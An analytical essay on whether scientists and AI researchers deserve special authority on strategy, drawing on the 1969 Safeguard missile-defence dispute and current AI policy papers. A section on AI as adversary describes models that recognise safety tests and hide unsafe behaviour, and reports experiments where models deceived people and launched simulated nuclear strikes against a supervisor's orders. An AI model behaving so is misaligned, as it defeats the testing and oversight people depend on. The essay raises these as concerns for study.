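In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles. One of its main purposes was to protect Minuteman, the American long-range missiles in underground silos. Two months later John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, justified this by saying that a Soviet attack in 1975 might leave fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 American long-range missiles, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated*.

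Wohlstetter supported Safeguard, and George Rathjens, a professor at MIT, opposed it. Rathjens calculated that about a quarter of undefended Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by the SS-9, a large Soviet missile that could carry several warheads. Wohlstetter calculated that about 5 per cent would survive.

Rathjens said that the main difference was how far the Soviet Union could retarget some of its missiles to make up for others that failed. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. An attacker has 400 missiles with three warheads each and wants to destroy 1,000 silos. One missile in five fails, and each warhead from a working missile has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target.

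If the attacker has to assign every target in advance, 800 silos face one warhead and 200 face two, from different missiles. A silo survives one warhead with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24 and two with probability 0.24², or about 0.06, so roughly 204 silos survive. If the attacker can spot every failure and send another missile in its place, the 960 working warheads go to 960 different silos. The other 40 silos survive, along with 5 per cent of the 960, for a total of 88.

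But an attacker can get a similar result without retargeting. Suppose each missile carries five smaller warheads, each with an 85 per cent chance of destroying its target. The attacker can now aim two at every silo, and about 102 silos survive.

Two of Wohlstetter's defenders, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, wrote in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* that Wohlstetter had also published results for one-megaton warheads, the size Rathjens used, with no retargeting. They said these were essentially the same as his results for five-megaton warheads with some retargeting. If so, Rathjens had not found the source of the disagreement.

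Garwin, writing in the same collection, doubted that the Soviet Union would rely on retargeting. Changing an SS-9's targets might take hours of mechanical adjustment, or require computers to work out hundreds of flight paths in seconds. If he were planning the attack, he would want enough warheads to send two to every silo. That would take a larger force, so part of the dispute was about what the Soviet government would choose to build.

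In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to look into the professional conduct of the debate. The resulting report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. The society's committee found numerous lapses by Rathjens, the physicist Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner, by then president of MIT. It criticised the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky less severely, and praised Wohlstetter. Among the lapses it found was that the three MIT men had counted the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites as the cost of defending Minuteman.

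Five of the society's thirteen council members dissented, arguing that it had no business judging the conduct of individuals. The three MIT professors were not members and had refused to take part, and the committee had judged them by guidelines it wrote during the same inquiry. Three other scientists, George Kistiakowsky, Herbert Scoville and Herbert York, complained that Wohlstetter had suggested in his letter which issues to examine, and that the society had cut those passages from the published version. Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, replied that the MIT group had received the full letter in 1969 and that nobody had shown any of the findings to be wrong. His reply reasonably defends the findings, but it does not justify the choice of questions.

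Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst, thought that choice was the committee's worst mistake. The purpose of counting surviving Minuteman missiles was to decide how much protection they needed, but the United States could also retaliate with bombers and submarine-launched Polaris missiles. He thought the differences between the two calculations had no real significance once those forces were included. The committee had conceded near the end of its report that the public debate failed to deal with this "most fundamental issue".

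Garwin attacked the committee's rule about the burden of proof. Under this rule, supporters of Safeguard had to describe only one reasonable future scenario in which it would be desirable, while opponents had to show that it was undesirable in every such scenario. By that standard, almost any insurance policy is worth buying at any price.

Wohlstetter's side seems to have been more careful about the survival calculation, but the physicists had the better argument about whether Safeguard would work. Garwin pointed out that its defence of Minuteman depended on two radars, which the Soviet Union could attack with missiles it already had. Safeguard would therefore help only against a force big enough to threaten Minuteman but too small to overwhelm the defence, and he thought that range was narrow. Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the critics assumed a more resourceful Soviet Union when they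 assessed the defence than when they assessed the threat. They also said that the United States could expand Safeguard as the threat grew. The charge of inconsistency is partly fair, but expansion would have cost more, and Congress was voting on the system as proposed.

Garwin, though a physicist, was reasoning about an adversary who adapts, much as Wohlstetter recommended. Rathjens listed operations analysis among his professional specialities and had directed a division that evaluated weapon systems, so he does not fit the stereotype of the unworldly scientist either. The mistakes the committee found in his work were in the strategists' own kind of analysis, in which he had long experience.

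### Whether the scientists simply lacked power

In a report on Szilard, Bohr and their colleagues, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that prestige, access, expertise and good reasoning are not enough, and that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably has to be the person making them. Their explanation of the atomic scientists' failures therefore does not depend on the quality of the scientists' advice. Bohr's experience supports their argument. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb, and Roosevelt told him that he agreed. The next month, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly decided to keep the project hidden and to put Bohr under surveillance.

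Palladium compares Szilard with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research. In 1940 Bush wanted a new research organisation that would report directly to the president. He first won over people in the armed forces, Congress and the White House, then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. He generally left policy to generals and statesmen. Szilard met Byrnes in 1945 and asked for a group of scientists to advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression".

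Officials in Washington thought Szilard's expertise counted only on technical problems. Wohlstetter took much the same view of scientists twenty years later, but he also wanted people to judge a scientist's advice by the study behind it. An official can use the distinction between technical and other problems to dismiss advice without considering it. Burja and Lerangis may well be right about why nobody followed Szilard's advice, but their explanation doesn't show whether anyone should have followed it.

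It is too strong even as an explanation. Roosevelt made the decision in 1940, and Bush got what he wanted by persuading him. Szilard held no office when he campaigned after the war for civilian control of atomic energy, yet General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, suspected him of writing the law that established it. Lanouette concludes that scientists are often most effective when they create institutions that affect policy indirectly. The strategists' influence was often indirect too. *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a history of social science and nuclear strategy, finds that they more often influenced presidents and senior officials by shaping how they thought about nuclear weapons than by drafting their plans.

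However, Szilard's success was limited. Many other people wanted civilian control, so it is hard to say how much credit he deserves. He never got international control, which would have needed the agreement of both the American and Soviet governments.

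## Whether the argument applies to AI researchers

People have debated the authority of AI researchers, but no published work on AI policy appears to cite "Strategy and the Natural Scientists". Some papers do cite Wohlstetter's other work or that of his colleagues. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an institute that would do for AI what RAND did for nuclear weapons, and cites Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* as part of RAND's achievement. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites his colleague Brodie.

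### Who should lead

The view closest to Wohlstetter's is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded an AI data company. They separate the technical parts of AI risk from what they call wicked problems, which have no agreed definition or final test of success. For example, an engineer can write software that makes an AI chip report its location, but getting governments to enforce export controls and tell their allies about suspicious shipments is a wicked problem. They conclude that managing AI risk is "not primarily a technical challenge".

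Yet they also rely on the reputation of scientists, pointing out that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, regard an intelligence explosion as a credible risk that could lead to human extinction. (In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI faster and faster until people are left far behind.) It makes sense to ask these three whether AI can speed up its own development, because that is largely a technical question. But citations measure a researcher's influence on other researchers. They are much weaker evidence that the researcher can judge whether governments would let such a process run, which also affects the risk of extinction.

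The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the researchers' authority for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that powerful technologies change society slowly, because people and organisations have to change how they work. If so, much of AI's effect depends on things that AI researchers do not study. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that he thought adoption mattered more than the technology in armed forces. Individuals have taken up AI quickly, with roughly one person in ten using large models by early 2026, but starting to use a model is much easier than reorganising an army.

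The case for giving researchers a larger role is strongest where policy needs a tool that nobody has built. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a precedent from the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors have nothing comparable for AI. Methods for reading the inner workings of a neural network are not yet good enough to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

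This is a good reason for AI researchers to lead the work on verification, but a weaker one for them to help lead arms control as a whole, as the paper's title recommends. Physicists could build the neutron detector, but negotiators could not use it to decide which missile to ban. Fujimoto and Benz make a judgement about diplomacy when they concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come and suggest that governments start with confidence-building measures.

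For OpenAI's paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and concluded that AI companies should reduce the technical uncertainties that make it hard for leaders to plan. One uncertainty on their list, whether computing capacity will become a decisive resource for national power, is only partly technical. A company can say how much computing a model needs, but whether computing capacity makes a country more powerful also depends on its army, its allies and what its rivals do.

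The same paper has a good example of technical facts affecting strategy, in which one of two rival countries is permanently behind in AI. That country loses little by waiting if AI improves gradually, but if AI may suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, it has a reason to sabotage the leader's projects before that happens. If sabotage were certain to work and meant a loss of 30 units, while domination by its rival meant a loss of 100, the country would do better to attack when it thought the chance of a sudden, decisive advance was above 30 per cent. AI researchers may be the best judges of the real chance, but the government that is behind will act on its own estimate. Governments can be badly wrong about a rival's weapons, as the missile gap showed.

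Wallsten's institute would go furthest in separating strategy from technical work. It would have about fourteen resident scholars, including computer scientists and AI safety researchers, and would cost about $12 million a year. It would not need access to companies' private models, because it would study actors, incentives and institutions. That is a surprising choice for an institute meant to imitate RAND, where Wohlstetter's team needed the range of particular bombers and the cost of particular bases. A study of how countries compete over AI will probably need equally specific facts about what the systems can do. Wallsten also acknowledges that RAND failed seriously, above all in Vietnam, where its analysts assumed people would behave predictably and rationally.

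### When the AI system is the adversary

Wohlstetter's contrast between nature and a hostile government may not hold for AI. If an AI system can recognise a safety test, it may behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

Suppose a test catches 95 of every 100 unsafe models, provided that they behave in the test as they would in use. If 60 of the 100 can recognise the test and hide their behaviour, it will catch only about 38. The test is then part of an opposed system, and an engineer who relied on the figure of 95 would be making the same mistake as an analyst who assumed that the enemy would leave the bomber bases alone.

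There is some evidence that models can work against the people supervising them. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) with twelve language models in simulated settings. Models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. A simulated strike is weak evidence about a real one, since a model may respond as if the scenario were fiction, but it does show that designers cannot assume a model will obey.

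If an AI system is the adversary, AI researchers have an advantage over the physicists, who had no special access to Soviet leaders. AI researchers can copy a model, put it in the same situation a thousand times, change its training and see what happens. This is an important exception to Wohlstetter's argument because many of these researchers worry most about losing control of AI systems.

Some AI researchers, such as those who make models faster or cheaper, may know little about how models behave under pressure. Experiments also have limits. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of an intelligence explosion at full scale without risking disaster. They compare controlling the explosion to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. If that comparison is right, people who study institutions may also have something to contribute.

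Wohlstetter's argument applies much as it did in 1964 when the adversary is another government. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that adversaries in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence can lose. For example, if one player hides a coin in either hand at random, the other will guess the correct hand only half the time, however intelligent it is. War offers more choices than this game, and a more intelligent player might find one that its opponent has not thought of. But a researcher who knows only how intelligent an AI system is cannot say who will win.

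Political leaders also have to be willing to use the technology. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests consider a country whose AI might let it destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike. Its leader would have to fire hundreds of warheads, relying on a capability that nobody could test in advance. An AI researcher can estimate how well the system would find the targets, but that expertise is not much use for judging whether the leader would take that risk. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also warn that researchers at the leading AI companies rarely talk to experts on nuclear deterrence.

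Strategists also disagree with one another, so if disagreement among eminent physicists was a reason not to defer to them, the same reason applies to eminent strategists. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable. Frelinger and Mueller argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that the United States should prepare for whatever happens rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

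There are also questions that neither group can settle by knowing more. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what level of risk would be acceptable, and Compton chose three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead. Calculating the risk was a job for physicists, but on this account a physicist also chose the limit, which was a decision about everyone else's lives.

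### Forecasting records

Wohlstetter had no good way to compare physicists' judgement with other people's, but some data now exist for AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The experts gave an AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

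The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. On this question, the experts scored about 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Across four questions about AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The experts, who knew more about the technology, were more accurate than the superforecasters but still forecast poorly.

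Experts also disagree a good deal about what AI will do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If a government asks one AI researcher when a development will happen, the answer will depend heavily on which researcher it asks.

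Most of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than the warnings of imminent superintelligence from heads of AI companies. The company heads may know things about their unreleased models that the panel did not, but they also have a financial interest in saying that progress will be fast.

The superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. By December 2026 leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate may have been below 80 per cent, but the public's date already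 looks much too late.

Specialists in politics can also overreach when they make technical forecasts. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, argues that stories about artificial general intelligence rest on a misunderstanding of politics and war. That claim is within his expertise, but he also puts the chance of such a system by 2041 at "approximately zero". In the June 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would outdo top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, and 2047 as the median date if it did. That implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2047. Lindsay's milestone is more demanding, since his system would have to exceed people in every area of thought. But his main argument, that computers do not care about anything, is not a good reason for near certainty, because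 a system can prove a theorem without caring about it.

These records support trusting AI researchers somewhat more about how fast AI will improve, but they are not evidence about the researchers' judgement of policy.

### Money and influence

A knowledgeable adviser with a good record may still have a reason to mislead. In his book *Strange Stability*, the historian of science Benjamin Wilson argues that many Cold War scientists gained money and power by advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private. Nathan Matias (2026) applies Wilson's argument to AI in an essay also called *Strange Stability*.

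Matias retells Wilson's account of how Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became accidental whistleblowers by writing an article against a weapon in *Scientific American*. By this account, their first draft supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors steered them to the opposite conclusion. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Readers should have known about the contracts, but Garwin's income has no bearing on whether he was right about Safeguard's two vulnerable radars.

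Matias suspects that some well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse want to recreate the job security that military spending gave the physicists. He also thinks insiders can steer policy by defining words such as "safety" and "alignment", as their predecessors did with "stability". Wallsten finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use, so the term is open to this kind of steering. Matias admits that independent researchers like him are also making a financial argument when they call for independent testing of AI.

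Still, Wilson has letters and receipts for the physicists, and Matias offers nothing comparable for the AI researchers he suspects. The accusation is also too easy to make. Lindsay argues that a company can gain from alarm, since strict rules may keep out smaller competitors. It can also gain from reassurance, since customers and governments will then leave it alone. Because the company can gain either way, its motive doesn't show whether the warning or the reassurance is true.

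Interests matter more when outsiders cannot check what an expert says. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and hold much of the evidence about their own models. Wallsten describes how, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a firm promise in its safety policy not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it was the leading company and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. The company therefore judges both the danger it poses and its position in the race, and has a financial stake in both answers. Wohlstetter's objection to scientists did not depend on bias, but there is good reason to worry about bias as well in the case of AI.

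### Whether to slow cryptography research

Advice about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, shows how technical and political claims can mix. Pruet and colleagues are concerned that AI is getting better at the mathematics behind codes, including new codes designed to withstand quantum computers. They warn that a rival who could break a country's codes might fake its messages, which could worsen a crisis.

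Suppose an AI company finds a serious weakness in a widely used code, and an intelligence agency asks it to pause the research. A cryptographer advises the company to continue. She says that more research will produce stronger codes, that other people will find the weakness anyway, and that the company should disclose it carefully.

Her claim about stronger codes is mostly technical. Cryptographers are the best judges of whether more research would produce stronger codes and how long it would take to trust them. But the people who run the systems at banks and hospitals are the ones to judge how quickly the new codes could be installed there. Installation can take a long time. Pruet and colleagues note that a method for breaking common codes with a quantum computer appeared in 1994, and that the American standards agency didn't announce a competition for replacements until 2015.

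A cryptographer's claim that other people will find a weakness is partly strategic. She can judge how hard it would be to find, but intelligence analysts should know more about who is looking for it and who might steal it. History gives some support both to her claim and to the view that secrecy can work for a time. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and kept it secret for years before outsiders published the idea.

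Whether pausing is safer can depend on how much continued research leaks to a rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a weakness, and that repairing it takes five years if research continues and eight if it pauses. The chance that the rival finds it before the repair is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, if research continues, and 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent, if it pauses. On these figures the cryptographer is right. But if leaks from continued research raise the rival's yearly chance to 20 per cent, the risk over five years is about 67 per cent, and pausing is safer. The two policies are equally risky if leaks raise the yearly chance to about 16 per cent. The cryptographer's expertise helps her estimate the repair time and part of the yearly chance. The agency may know more about the rival, but it may also want to keep the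 weakness secret so that it can read foreign messages.

Careful disclosure also involves a choice about whom to protect first. Telling the public about a weakness helps people who can replace their systems quickly but exposes those who can't. Keeping it secret leaves everyone relying on a code that a few officials and companies know to be weak. Experts can show how many people each choice would endanger, but their expertise doesn't settle whose safety should come first. The cryptographer and the head of the agency have the same standing on that question as anyone else who depends on the codes.
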